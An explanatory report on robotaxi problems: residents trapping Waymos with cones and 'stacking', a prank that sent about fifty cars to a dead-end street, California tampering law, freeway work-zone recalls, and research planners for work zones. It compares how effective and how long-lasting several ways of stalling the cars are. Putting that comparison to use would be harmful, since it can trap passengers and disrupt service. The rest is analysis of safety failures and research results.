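In Santa Monica, California, residents blocked Waymos on their way to and from two charging lots that opened in January 2025. RetailWire reports that cones on nearby streets made the cars stop and that parked cars blocked the entrances. Residents also walked in front of a Waymo so that several more backed up behind it, which they called "stacking the Waymos".

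Stacking lets each protester stop more cars than coning did. At Duboce Park in 2023, Safe Street Rebel had to reach each car separately, while in Santa Monica one person on foot could block a whole line of cars. But the line can move again as soon as that person steps aside.

Vice's *California Residents Are Revolting Against Waymo Self-Driving Cars* says that the residents put their cones on the hoods, imitating Safe Street Rebel. They probably put them in the street instead, since Palisades News' *Waymo Faces Escalating Tensions in Santa Monica Over Noise Complaints* also describes cones as a way to keep cars out of the lots. Staff at the lots called the police several times, but the police made no arrests, according to ArcaMax.

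The man who trapped and egged Waymos in Denver in autumn 2026 blocked them with his Toyota Corolla and with cones from its trunk. Jalopnik reports that he occasionally left the cars boxed in. Waymo had opened in Denver only that September, so the roughly 30 incidents by late November averaged at least one every three days. At that pace, one man could hardly disrupt a service of more than 100 cars, but he needed no accomplices and only equipment that fit in a trunk.

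At least one of the cars was occupied. Jeff Hunley, who was riding to the Union Station neighbourhood, filmed the man from inside and said he felt safe, according to Attack of the Fanboy. He doubted that the man had noticed him. Even Safe Street Rebel, which meant to spare passengers, almost put a cone on an occupied car, so an attacker who doesn't check for passengers will probably trap more of them.

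### Fifty Waymos on a dead-end street

In July 2025 Riley Walz, a 23-year-old software engineer, gathered about 50 people at dusk to order Waymos to what he called San Francisco's longest dead-end street. Hoodline (2025) places the street at Telegraph Hill Boulevard, below Coit Tower, while SFist's *50 Waymos Sent to Dead-End SF Street In Prankster's DDoS Attack* (2025) places it near the Presidio, but only as a guess. Nobody got in, and the cars left after about ten minutes. Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee.

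Walz called it the first Waymo DDoS, short for distributed denial of service. The comparison with a website attack is a good one because the crowd attacked the dispatch system with valid orders and did not have to interfere with a car. If all 50 cars came and waited ten minutes, the prank tied up 500 vehicle-minutes for $250. On its best night in 2023, Safe Street Rebel tied up roughly 100 to 140 vehicle-minutes.

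But these were barely stalls, because the cars waited for late passengers, as they are supposed to, and then left by themselves. Futurism's *End of the Road* quotes Walz's guess that it was much like the end of a big concert. An unplanned jam can be worse. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* reports one passenger's account of sitting behind a cluster of Waymos for 50 minutes.

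After the prank, Waymo disabled rides nearby until the next morning, according to Fortune's *A San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos* (2026). De Boer's *Hackers Block US Road With 50 Self-Driving Cars in Cyber Attack* says this affected a two-block radius. A limit on how many cars Waymo sends to a dead-end street would prevent a repeat without closing the area, and it would also help after concerts.

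### Would any obstacle do?

Obstacles other than cones can probably stall a robotaxi too, as long as they leave it no way around. A man's body was enough on Mission Street, and a parked car was enough at the Santa Monica lots. The Denver police report says the man sometimes threw eggs while sitting in his Corolla, which suggests the Corolla alone could hold a Waymo for a while, though he may have put the cones out first and got back in.

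A single vehicle is not always enough to stop a robotaxi. On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while a crew cleared debris. A Waymo reached the front of the stopped traffic, edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. Potter reports that one officer swerved to close the gap, and the Waymo returned to its lane. The first obstacle had not been enough because the planner could still find a possible path past it.

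The cones in Denver may have made the blockage harder to get around. A Corolla can block the way ahead, and a few cones can close the gaps beside it and stay in place after the driver leaves.

Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, suggests that cones trap the cars because the cars are programmed to treat them as no-go zones and because the cones obstruct the cameras. Cones standing on the road are unlikely to obstruct the cameras, since they are well below the sensors on the roof. The cars may be programmed to treat cones as no-go zones, but the stalls don't require it, since a planner that keeps a safety buffer from every object would also stop for a ring of boxes.

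The means differ more in how long they last than in whether they stop the car:

| Means | Does it work after the person leaves? | What frees the car |
|---|---|---|
| Cone on the hood | Yes | Somebody removes the cone, and possibly resets the car |
| Cones on the road around the car | Yes | Somebody moves the cones |
| Vehicle parked across its path | Yes, if the vehicle stays | The owner or a tow truck moves it |
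| Person standing in front | No | The person leaves, or police move them |
| Many cars ordered to one street | For about ten minutes | The cars stop waiting for passengers and leave |

Because the way really is blocked in these cases, curing the overcaution that PlanFuzz exposed would free very few of the cars.

### What California's vehicle laws cover

California's law on tampering supports Waymo's case against coning better than the company's charge of vandalism did. Under Section 10852 of the California Vehicle Code, which dates from 1959, nobody may "wilfully injure or tamper with any vehicle" without the owner's consent (Justia, *CA Veh Code § 10852*, 2011). The section lists tampering separately from injury, so tampering is an offence even when nothing breaks. The maximum penalty is a year in county jail and a $1,000 fine, according to Shouse Law.

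Whether putting a cone on the hood counts as tampering depends on how the word is defined. Cron, Israels & Stark's *Vehicle Code 10852 VC*, a page by a law firm, defines it as interfering with a vehicle, for example by altering its appearance or function. It adds that prosecutors need to show only that the act was deliberate, not that it was meant to do harm. Coning fits that definition fairly well, because the cone is meant to stop the car from working as a taxi. A defence lawyer could argue that the activists altered nothing and that the car behaved as designed. The law firm's summary does not settle how a court would rule.

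The section fits less well when nobody touches the car. If "interfering" covered everything that stops a vehicle, it would cover a pedestrian who crosses the street slowly, which can't be what the legislature meant in 1959. Placing cones on the road or standing in front of the car is therefore harder to prosecute as tampering, even though it stops the car just as effectively.

Section 10853 is about people who get onto or into vehicles. Justia's *CA Veh Code § 10853* (2024) gives three separate prohibitions:

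- climbing into or upon a vehicle with intent to commit malicious mischief, injury or another crime;
- trying to manipulate its levers, starting mechanism, brakes or any "other mechanism or device" while it is at rest and unattended;
- setting it in motion while it is at rest and unattended.

The first could apply to the men on the Waymo in the Marina District, if a prosecutor could prove intent. It does not apply to someone who reaches over the hood to place a cone. Covering a lidar might count as manipulating a device. But a court would then have to decide whether a robotaxi is "unattended" when it has no driver but has a remote team that answers its requests and perhaps a passenger in the back, a situation the drafters had no reason to consider.

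### Charges, a restraining order and a civil matter

Prosecutors have an easier case when someone damages the car. SFist's *Guy Seen Climbing Atop Waymo and Vandalizing It Charged* (2025) reports that San Francisco's district attorney charged a 45-year-old man in August 2025 with felony vandalism over four incidents involving Waymos. The district attorney alleges that in one of them he walked up to a Waymo with a passenger inside and stomped on the windshield until it caved in. The charges describe the damage to the cars and treat the passenger's situation only as a detail.

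Denver's prosecutors initially declined to charge the egg thrower. A spokesman said they did not believe a crime had occurred because there was no damage, and a deputy district attorney called it a civil matter. Waymo in effect disputed this by asking for charges in seven cases and reporting about $2,000 in costs. Jason Dunn, a former US attorney for Colorado, argued that the cleaning costs probably meet the test for criminal mischief, according to Head Topics' *Denver Vigilante Targets Waymo Robotaxis With Eggs And Cones*. That article puts cleaning at about $800 per incident, which does not fit a total of $2,000 for seven cases, let alone 30.

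The office later said that it was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the city attorney to find a legal way to stop the man. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that it was still unclear on 3 December whether police could charge him. The public argument was about egg on the paint. If he had only put out the cones, prosecutors would have had even less basis for a charge under their stated test, although the cones kept the car and anyone in it from moving.

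Calling it a civil matter doesn't help Waymo much either. Police have not publicly identified the man. In Santa Monica, Waymo sought but failed to get a temporary restraining order against a resident who had allegedly blocked its cars repeatedly. A court in another state might be more receptive, especially to a company whose cars had been egged 30 times, but a civil suit takes much longer than the few minutes needed to trap a car.

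### What Waymo does when people hold its cars

Waymo's reported responses did not change how its planner behaves. After the dead-end prank, the company stopped taking ride orders nearby. In Denver, its investigators reported seven incidents to the police, and it sent the cars for cleaning. Its spokesman Dan Mahoney called vandalism of any kind unacceptable and said the company supports any enforcement that officers think appropriate.

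A passenger's main protection is the support line. When someone attacked an occupied Waymo in San Francisco in January 2026, the passenger could only stay on the phone with support and wait, according to Hoodline. Support staff can call the police and calm the passenger, but they can't make the attacker leave.

### Whether protesters had another way to object

Blocking a robotaxi is easiest to defend when the car is empty and the street is quiet, but the person blocking it often can't control either condition. Fortune (2023) reported that, without provocation, robotaxis had already held up a bus in a narrow street and stopped just short of a light-rail train's path. A protester who stops a car in the same place causes the same delay, and passengers who have no say in the dispute bear the risk.

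The Santa Monica residents had a better argument than most. Newser's *Annoyed Neighbors Resort to 'Stacking the Waymos'* (2025) reports that Waymo opened the lots without telling them or city officials. The Independent, however, reports that the city had approved permits for the charging stations knowing they would run constantly. Either way, the neighbours learned of the lots when the cars arrived, and they could block a driveway more quickly than they could pursue a lawsuit.

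They could also act through the city, but that took about a year and a half. In July 2026 a court ordered Waymo to stop overnight operations at the lots while the case continued. On 14 August an appeal court suspended that order, allowing Waymo to run the lots around the clock again, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Court of Appeal Temporarily Stays Waymo Injunction* (2026).

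## Phoenix 2024 and the 2026 recall: Waymos that drove into work zones

People can trap a Waymo because it stops when it finds no clear way forward. At some work zones, though, Waymos have driven in instead of stopping. One ended up in the oncoming lanes of a Phoenix street in June 2024. In April and May 2026, Waymos entered freeway work zones at least 13 times, and the company recalled 3,871 vehicles to change their software. More Waymos drove into closed freeway lanes that autumn, and California barred the company from the state's freeways.

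### Phoenix, June 2024: a Waymo in the oncoming lanes

Shortly after 11 a.m. on 19 June 2024, a Phoenix police officer saw a Waymo driving east in the westbound lanes next to a construction area. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Driverless Waymo gets pulled over by police* gives the location as 7th and Osborn Road. When the officer switched on his lights, the car drove through the intersection, pulled into a parking lot and stopped. Nobody was inside, according to heise online's *Wrong-way driver*. When the officer said "Hi" at the driver's window, the car connected him to a support agent, who said he would review the video.

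The Independent's *Nobody's home* reports Waymo's explanation that the car "encountered inconsistent construction signage" and briefly entered an oncoming lane with no traffic. Waymo said something then kept the car from returning to the correct side for about 30 seconds, so it moved forward to clear the intersection and turned into the next parking lot.

Reports differ on what blocked the car's way back. FOX 10 Phoenix says it was the officer, while heise online says it was the signage. *Watch Phoenix police officer pull over driverless car going wrong way*, which relays the Arizona Republic's report, says the officer pulled up behind a car that was already blocked. If that is right, the officer did not cause the delay. The car may have got onto the wrong side of a row of cones or barriers and had to follow the row to its end.

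The officer said the car took off when he signalled it to stop. According to police dispatch records quoted by Police1, it also ran a red light and "freaked out". It probably ran the light while trying to clear the intersection. Headlines had also described the Chandler Waymo as fleeing.

Waymo did not say which signs contradicted each other, so outsiders can't judge how far they excuse the mistake. Bad signs may well have made the layout hard to interpret, but they don't explain why the car drove into the oncoming lanes. The planner can't simply forbid those lanes, because crews sometimes route traffic onto the other side of the road, with cones between the two directions. A Waymo that never crossed over would stall at every such layout, so the planner has to allow crossing and read the layout correctly each time.

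Heise online writes that remote staff should step in when a situation is unclear. They probably did not do so here, but this is less certain than Heise claims. The car may have misread the situation and never requested help, or it may have requested help and received a wrong answer, as in Chandler. Police cited nobody, although they told FOX 10 Phoenix that they can cite Waymo.

### Thirteen entries in five weeks

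The 2026 cases are better documented, because Waymo had to set out a chronology for NHTSA in recall 26E035. Waymo gives these dates in the version of 2 July:

- 11 April: One Waymo in Phoenix drives past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway work zone.
- 19 April: Five more Waymos in Phoenix do the same.
- 20 April: Waymo's Field Safety Committee, an internal body, begins to review the six events. It restricts freeway driving until staff have put operational measures in place.
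- 18 May: Seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between closure cones into freeway lanes where crews are working.
- 19 May: The committee restricts freeway driving again, this time until Waymo has found and addressed the root causes.
- 1 June: Waymo's Safety Board asks for more information.
- 8 June: The board decides on a recall.
- 16 June: Waymo begins to update the software.
- 25 June: Waymos begin to return to freeways.
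- 29 June: Every Waymo capable of driverless operation has the new software.

The measures that followed the Phoenix events were meant to improve how Waymo learned of and responded to freeway closures. Within a month, its cars were entering closed lanes in another state, so the measures were either too narrow or not good enough. In May, Waymo publicly stopped freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami just before a holiday weekend, as SFist (2026) reported.

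The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1547* (2026) groups the 13 events into one record. There may have been more than 13, because Waymo wrote that its committee had considered "these and other events" before imposing the May restriction.

The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect, although only 13 entries into work zones are on record. The defect was in software that the cars shared, so any of them might have made the same mistake at the same closure. Waymo owns all the cars, so no customer had to bring one in.

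In the first filing, dated 17 June, Waymo described the remedy only as software improvements and additional operational protocols. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter of the same day, described the remedy as still under development, though Waymo later said the update had begun on 16 June. The mismatch may have arisen because the letter was replying to a Waymo report dated 12 June. The details came only in July, when the new software was already in use.

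### The two causes

Waymo says in the filing that the cars failed to recognize the work zone, were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. It attributes the Phoenix entries to a failure to recognize the ramp closure signs. For the Bay Area, it lists both causes without saying how many of the seven cars each one affected.

Robotaxis have also failed to recognize work zones on city streets. The same failure can happen at a closed ramp, where a sign at the top announces the closure but the pavement beyond it may be clear. If the software misses the sign or doesn't connect it with the ramp, the stored map still shows an open road, and nothing prompts the car to slow down or ask for help.

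The ranking error is harder to picture. In the Bay Area, the cones closed the lane next to the one the Waymos were using. If a truck in front of a Waymo brakes hard, or a car starts to merge into its side, moving into an empty neighbouring lane is a good way to avoid a collision on an ordinary freeway, and a closed lane is likely to be emptier than an open one. At a 65 mph limit, the federal rule of two feet per mph also allows 130 feet between cones along a straight closure, enough room for a car in slow traffic to change lanes without touching one.

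Many planners choose between paths by adding up penalties. Waymo has not published its method, but invented numbers show how a ranking can go wrong. If braking hard behind the truck has a penalty of 6 and moving into the coned-off lane has a penalty of 4, the car moves over. If the penalty for the closed lane is 20, the car brakes instead. But if that penalty is 1,000, the car would stay in its lane even if the truck were about to crush it. Waymo writes that the update prioritizes work zones "more appropriately" over other hazards, which suggests a new weighting rather than an absolute ban.

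This cause doesn't fit any of the four points at which a vehicle can fail at a work zone. In the Bay Area, some vehicles' planning software may have interpreted the cones correctly but still allowed a path it should have ruled out.

### What a passenger saw

Elliot Slade was riding home to San Francisco with his fiancée on the night of the Bay Area work-zone entries. In Johns (2026), *Trapped in a haywire Waymo*, he says the car came to a work zone on US 101 about five minutes into the trip. "There were signs. There were lights. There were cones," he said. The car first tried to merge into other lanes, then went through the cones and immediately sped up. A highway patrol car chased it, and someone shouted at the Waymo to stop. The car eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential neighbourhood, and Slade took an Uber home.

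He told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached the merge. This fits the ranking error fairly well, because a car that can't find a gap in merging traffic is surrounded by hazards it must avoid, and the lane behind the cones offers a way out. A failure to recognize the zone would also fit, particularly since the car accelerated once inside.

Waymo does not identify individual passengers in the filing, but the date, the road and the cones all match, so Slade's car was very probably one of the seven. Other parts of his story go beyond what Waymo has confirmed:

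- **Hitting cones.** Slade wrote that the car "blasted through cones". Waymo wrote that its cars drove between them.
- **The police chase.** Waymo does not describe one, though its remedy includes a better response to emergency vehicles when a car may be in a work zone.
- **Trucks.** Slade wrote that the car swerved around huge construction trucks. Waymo mentions active construction and driving "at speed", but no near misses.
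- **Remote control.** According to SFist, Slade posted a second video showing that a remote operator had taken over the car before the trouble began. The filing contains nothing to support this.

The claim that a remote operator drove Slade's car at highway speed is the most doubtful, because it contradicts Waymo's account that remote staff advise its cars but do not steer them. A passenger could easily mistake a notice that remote staff were helping for one that they were driving. If they were helping, bad advice might have contributed to the car entering the work zone, but Waymo doesn't list that as a cause.

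Slade told CBS News that he had expected to die in the car (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). His account shows how little a passenger could do about the danger, though his fear isn't a measure of how great it was. By contrast, Joel Johnson's car was mostly standing still while it was stuck among cones in Chandler.

### How the June remedy was supposed to work

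Waymo lists six changes in the July filing. Only some address a cause, while the others are meant to reduce the harm after a car has driven into a work zone.

| Change | Problem it addresses | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Better recognition of freeway work zones | Failure to recognize the zone | Before entry |
| Better advance identification of planned zones | Failure to recognize the zone | Before the car gets there |
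| Higher priority for work zones over other hazards | Wrong ranking | When the planner chooses a path |
| Lower speed when the car may be in a zone | Uncertainty about the zone | At the edge of the zone or inside it |
| Better response to emergency vehicles when the car may be in a zone | Police or other responders can't stop the car | Inside the zone |
| More remote assistance after a car enters a zone | The car can't sort out the situation alone | Inside the zone |

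Identifying closures in advance would have been most useful in Phoenix, where they were planned. Scott Moura of UC Berkeley told Johns that road agencies already feed closure data into exchanges that connect to vehicles.

Better recognition alone would not correct a bad ranking, because the software could identify a closed lane with certainty and still rank entering it as a smaller risk than a merging truck. If the software didn't recognize the zone, a better ranking wouldn't help either, since it can't rank a closure it hasn't detected. The Bay Area cars needed both changes unless Waymo could establish that only one cause was responsible. The wording "and/or" suggests that it could not, or that different cars failed for different reasons.

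The lower speed applies when the car detects that it *may* be in a work zone. Suppose it has detected two cones and a flashing light but estimates only a 30% chance of a closure. That may not justify stopping on a freeway, but it does justify slowing down, which gives the car more time to gather evidence and would make any crash less severe. However, a car that doesn't detect a possible work zone won't slow down, so the first cause can still make this part of the remedy fail.

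Slowing down also makes remote assistance more useful. Ten seconds is not long for a person to look at an unfamiliar scene, understand the cones and reply, and a car at 65 mph travels about 950 feet in that time. At 25 mph it travels about 370 feet. But even at the lower speed, remote assistance can't keep a car out of a work zone if it begins after the car has entered.

Waymo doesn't specify what the additional remote assistance is. It may be an automatic alert that prompts staff to check a car even if it hasn't requested help, or a wider choice of instructions that staff can send, such as an order to stop. An alert would help more, because a car that misreads a closure with high confidence doesn't request help.

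### Closed lanes again in the autumn

Freeway service resumed in the summer, and in August Waymo expanded its area across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Waymos then began entering work zones again. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that three entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The incident with the patrol cars on Interstate 280 happened the next day.

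The DMV barred driverless Waymos from California's freeways on 11 November. In KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman calls the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones with workers and equipment. He notes that the new incidents came after the corrective actions that followed 18 May. Waymo kept running on ordinary streets but also suspended freeway service in its other markets.

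On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes. It covers 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The three on 9 November may be the Burlingame cars, but the DMV's date for those is four days earlier. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

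The June update evidently did not solve the problem, but it may have reduced it. Waymo listed 13 entries over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 over the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The daily rate fell by about 20%, which is small enough to be chance. The two filings may also count different things, since a closed lane is not always a work zone. If the cars drove many more freeway miles in the autumn, as the larger service area suggests, the rate per mile fell further. Waymo has the mileage data to calculate that rate, and the DMV should ask for it.

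### More than 10,000 work zones a day

When Waymo paused freeway rides in May, it said in a statement quoted by SFist that its vehicles safely navigate construction zones "more than 10,000 times each day".

At that rate, Waymos would have passed about 380,000 work zones in the 38 days in which the 13 entries occurred, or one entry for every 29,000 work zones passed. This ratio is not the chance that a Waymo enters a closed freeway.

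All 13 entries were on freeways, but the 10,000 passages cover work zones of every kind. Most were probably on city streets, because Waymo uses freeways on only some of its trips. eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides in the US* (2025) reports that when freeway rides began in November 2025, Waymo offered them to select riders and only where the freeway was "meaningfully faster". Waymo also restricted freeway driving for part of the period, which further reduced freeway encounters.

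Many passages through work zones are also easy, such as driving past a van and four cones on the far side of the road. The relevant denominator is the number of times a Waymo met a closed ramp or lane that its route or planner might have led it into. If that happened in one passage in 1,000, there would have been ten cases a day, or 380 over the period, and 13 entries would make a failure rate of 3.4%. The one-in-1,000 share is hypothetical, but it shows that the two published numbers can't establish how reliable the system is at closures.

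The entries also came in clusters, with five on one day and seven on another. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same layout. The failure rate on 18 May was 100% if only seven Waymos reached the closures, but 1% if 700 did. A five-week average hides that night's rate, which is the one that matters to a crew working behind the cones.

Waymo's claim is still some evidence that ordinary work zones are no longer much of an obstacle for its cars. If the cars routinely misread cones, 10,000 passages a day would produce far more than 13 known entries. But the claim is weak evidence about how the cars handle the rare layout where several of them fail in one night.

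### Stopping too readily and driving through

A car that is less ready to stop for cones is readier to pass them. This follows from the decision itself, whoever writes the software. Let *p* be the probability, as the software estimates it, that the lane ahead is closed. Let *E* be the cost of entering a closed lane and *S* the cost of stopping at an open one. Stopping is the better choice when

*p* × *E* > (1 − *p*) × *S*, which is the same as *p* > *S* ÷ (*S* + *E*).

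On a quiet street, a needless stop annoys the drivers behind, while entering a closed lane could put the car in a trench. If *E* is 10 and *S* is 1, the car should stop whenever *p* exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. It will then stop at many open lanes, and people will complain about stalls.

On a freeway, a needless stop is dangerous in itself, because the traffic behind may not be able to brake in time. If *S* rises to 5 and *E* stays at 10, the threshold rises to a third. A car that thinks there is a 20% chance of a closure should therefore stop on the street and keep going on the freeway. It isn't being reckless on the freeway, but it will sometimes enter a closed lane. (Entering one at speed is also worse than entering one slowly, so *E* ought to rise too. A developer who raises only *S* gets a car that drives through cones.)

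Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better recognition can reduce both. If the software gave closed lanes a 95% probability of being closed and open lanes 2%, it would make the right choice at either threshold. The better recognition in Waymo's remedy is therefore more valuable than the new priorities, but it is also harder to deliver. For probabilities in between, slowing down is a useful third option because it is less disruptive than stopping and less dangerous than entering fast.

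After slowing down, though, the car still has to decide whether to continue. In May 2026, Waymo recalled vehicles because on faster roads they "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane that might be impassable, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A Waymo would repeat the mistake of detecting a danger but not responding fully if it suspected a closure, slowed to 30 mph and continued between the cones.

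Waymos have also started moving too soon after stopping correctly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus and set off again while its red lights were still flashing. According to AutoSpies, the other recall of 19 November concerns a Waymo that stopped at an officer's signal, lost track of him behind passing traffic and rolled forward into a collision. Brad Templeton suspected that a similarly short memory caused the repeated stalls in Chandler. A car that doesn't retain an instruction can thus either move too soon or stall, and better memory, like better recognition, would reduce both errors.

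None of this establishes that Waymo made its cars bolder to reduce the earlier stalls and that this caused the freeway entries. The cars of 2021 and 2026 ran different software on different kinds of road, and Waymo has not published how their readiness to stop changed in between. The same driving system can also show both too much caution and too little, as Liu and colleagues found in Autoware.Universe.

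The DMV told CBS News that it would review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo could quickly reduce entries into work zones by making its cars stop whenever they detect a possible cone, but on a freeway that would put stationary cars in front of fast traffic. A useful test for regulators would therefore count needless stops as well as entries, over a known number of closures.

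## Work-zone datasets, trained planners and advance closure data

Better recognition of work zones would reduce both stalls and entries into closed lanes, but Waymo doesn't publish how well its cars recognize them. Since 2024, other researchers have measured this for their own software, mostly with a public collection of labelled images called ROADWork. Training on these images greatly helps software find work-zone objects, but improves its choice of path less. Road agencies can also tell a car about a closure before the car arrives, if somebody has recorded it.

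### ROADWork: finding the objects

Ghosh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University posted the ROADWork dataset in 2024 and published a later version at ICCV, a computer-vision conference, in 2025. They built it because older driving datasets contain very few work zones. They searched two large ones and found fewer than 1,000 work-zone images, 0.4% of one dataset and 2.3% of the other.

The 2024 version has 7,416 images from more than 5,000 work zones in 18 US cities. The researchers took about a third of them with an iPhone while driving around Pittsburgh and picked the rest from a company's road-inspection videos. They outlined 15 kinds of object, including cones, drums, barriers, workers and arrow boards, and transcribed the signs, which had 360 different texts. One person wrote a short description of every scene. For scenes with video, the researchers used software to reconstruct the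 car's path and draw it on the image. The published version is larger, and Sahu and colleagues count 4,375 videos and 9,650 key frames in it.

Ghosh and colleagues first tested two general-purpose detectors, which look for any object the user names. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects, outlines them badly or reports objects that aren't there. The two detectors scored 2.9 and 4.2, while an older type of detector scored 29.9 after training on ROADWork.

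The general-purpose detectors may still have been able to detect cones despite their low scores. The score averages over all 15 categories, and the detectors had little chance to learn names like "tubular marker" or "vertical panel", which few people would write in a photo caption. One of the detectors was good enough to help the researchers find candidate images. A score of 29.9 is also far from reliable.

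Signs were harder still. A program that reads text in photos got 13.2% of the words right on small, distant signs, and enlarging each sign first raised this to 34.5%. A phone camera is a poor substitute for a robotaxi's cameras, but the difficulty matters on a freeway, where a car has to read a ramp closure sign early enough to stay off the ramp.

Work zones also look different from city to city. The researchers trained a detector on labels from one city, tried to adapt it to other cities, and compared it with a detector trained on labels from all of them. The adapted detector scored 5.4 points lower on cones, 13.8 lower on barricades and 20.7 lower on vertical panels. A company entering a new city can therefore expect its cars to recognize cones better than barricades or vertical panels.

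### ROADWork: finding the path

In a second experiment, Ghosh and colleagues gave a network a picture and the first five points of the human driver's path, and had it predict the other 15. They trained two versions of the network on ROADWork's recorded paths, but only one had also learned to recognize work-zone objects.

Recognizing the objects raised the share of paths within half a degree of the driver's from 67.2% to 75.3%, and the share of endpoints from 43.7% to 53.6%. This is a strict test, since half a degree is about 26 cm at 30 m. But 6.8% of the better network's endpoints were more than 5 degrees off, which is over 2.6 m at 30 m, most of a lane.

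The network failed at heavily blocked sites. It also tended to choose the vehicle ahead as its goal. Following that vehicle is often sensible, and Brad Templeton thought it would have helped the Waymo in Chandler. But it does not help on an empty street, and is a bad idea if the vehicle ahead is a truck turning into the site. In one sequence, the network predicted a path through work-zone objects and corrected it only when the car was closer.

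### WorkDrive: stating a reason before choosing a path

WorkDrive is a vision-language model that must generate an explanation of its decision before it draws a path. Jiang and colleagues built it because such models tend to fail to account for cones they have detected.

The researchers first needed examples of good explanations. Detection software listed the objects in each ROADWork scene with their rough position and distance. A large language model then turned the list into a sentence of the form "decision because of key factors". The researchers used these sentences to train a model with 8 billion parameters. For each scene, this model receives three images and five points of the path, and produces a reason, one of five steering actions (such as "Steer left") and 15 further points.

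The last stage of training rewarded the model when the curve of its path matched the steering action it had output. The researchers tested the model after each stage on 2,032 images from clips held out of training. In the table, average error is the mean distance in the image between points on the predicted path and those on the driver's.

| System | Average error (pixels) | Paths that hit an obstacle |
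|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, the best model without extra training | 16.09 | 17.4% |
| Smaller model trained on paths alone | 12.10 | 14.7% |
| With written reasons | 11.87 | 12.3% |
| With reasons and a declared steering action | 11.01 | 11.5% |
| With the reward for matching the two | 10.68 | 7.0% |

The written reasons reduced the average error by only 2%. Adding a choice between five steering actions cut it by another 7%, so choosing a direction seems to have helped more than explaining it. The reasons may have helped little because they rely partly on hindsight. The software that prepared the examples used the path the driver later took to mark the objects that mattered.

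The main weakness is the reward, which checks whether the path matches the declared action but not whether the action is right. A model that outputs the action "Steer right" and then steers right into a closed lane gets the full reward. The reward evidently still helped on this dataset, since collisions fell by more than a third.

According to Jiang and colleagues, *Work Zones Challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (Liao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to test vision-language planners in work zones. It diagnosed systematic failures and introduced REACT-Drive, which matches a failure to a stored collection of known ones and then corrects the path by rule. Jiang and colleagues consider this an effective repair but object that the model itself learns nothing about work zones. The method can also fix only failures that resemble those in the collection. Jiang and colleagues' system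 and REACT-Drive have not been compared directly, because REACT-Drive's code and model were not public.

### SAGE: separating the reading from the steering

A vision-language model may describe a work zone correctly and still draw a path into it, while a program that handles geometry well draws precise paths but doesn't know what the cones mean. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, combined the two. Their system works in four steps:

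1. A geometric module draws 120 possible paths. Half follow the visible road surface, and half also take account of cones, barriers and signs.
2. A ranking program puts the paths in order, using their shape and their distance from the detected objects.
3. A vision-language model states whether the lane is closed and on which side the hazard lies, then draws its own path. Candidates close to that path move up the order. This opinion has a weight of 30% and the geometric ranking 70%.
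4. A final check looks at whether the chosen path enters the work area, crosses the line of cones or ends on the hazard side. If it does, the check looks for a similar path that does none of these.

The researchers tested SAGE on 2,306 ROADWork scenes. The language model reduced the average error from 12.85 pixels to 11.74, and the final check left it almost unchanged at 11.79. Together, the language model and the final check cut the share of paths that broke a hard safety rule from 2.73% to 1.73%. WorkDrive had a lower average error of 10.68 pixels, but it used three images per scene and a different set of test scenes, so the figures don't establish which system is better.

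A good path was usually among the 120 candidates, and the errors came mainly from choosing the wrong one. The best candidate was on average only 6.04 pixels from the driver's path, less than half the error of the one the ranking program picked.

Even with a correct description of the scene, a model can choose an unsafe path. When Liu and colleagues gave two rival models a human-written description of each scene, about 5% of the models' paths still broke a hard safety rule, roughly three times SAGE's rate. When SAGE's own language model specified a side, it was correct 92.7% of the time. But when the researchers used the language model's path directly, 2.25% of paths ended on the hazard side, compared with 0.69% for the full system.

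SAGE remains weak in the hardest scenes. In 137 of them, continuing at the same speed and heading would have broken a hard rule. SAGE cut the failure rate in those scenes from 34.3% to 24.1%.

The language model is also slow. It takes 0.7 seconds for its reading and about 3 seconds for its complete output, while the geometric module takes about a quarter of a second for each half of its candidates. A car at 25 mph travels about 34 m in 3 seconds. The test assumed that the language model's result was ready when the geometric module made its choice.

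### WZPlanner: training in a simulator and then driving

Sahu and colleagues tested software by having it drive in CARLA, an open-source simulator. An operator sets out cones and barriers and drives through once. Software then replays the scene by day, at dusk and at night, with and without rain. This produced 149,478 simulated images, to which the researchers added 5,178 real ones. Creating a new layout therefore takes a few minutes of an operator's time rather than a search through thousands of hours of video.

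Their planner outputs curves for the edges of the lanes, the edges of the work zone and one or two paths. Drawing the work zone's edges as separate curves addresses the rubber-band error of grouping cones from opposite sides of a road.

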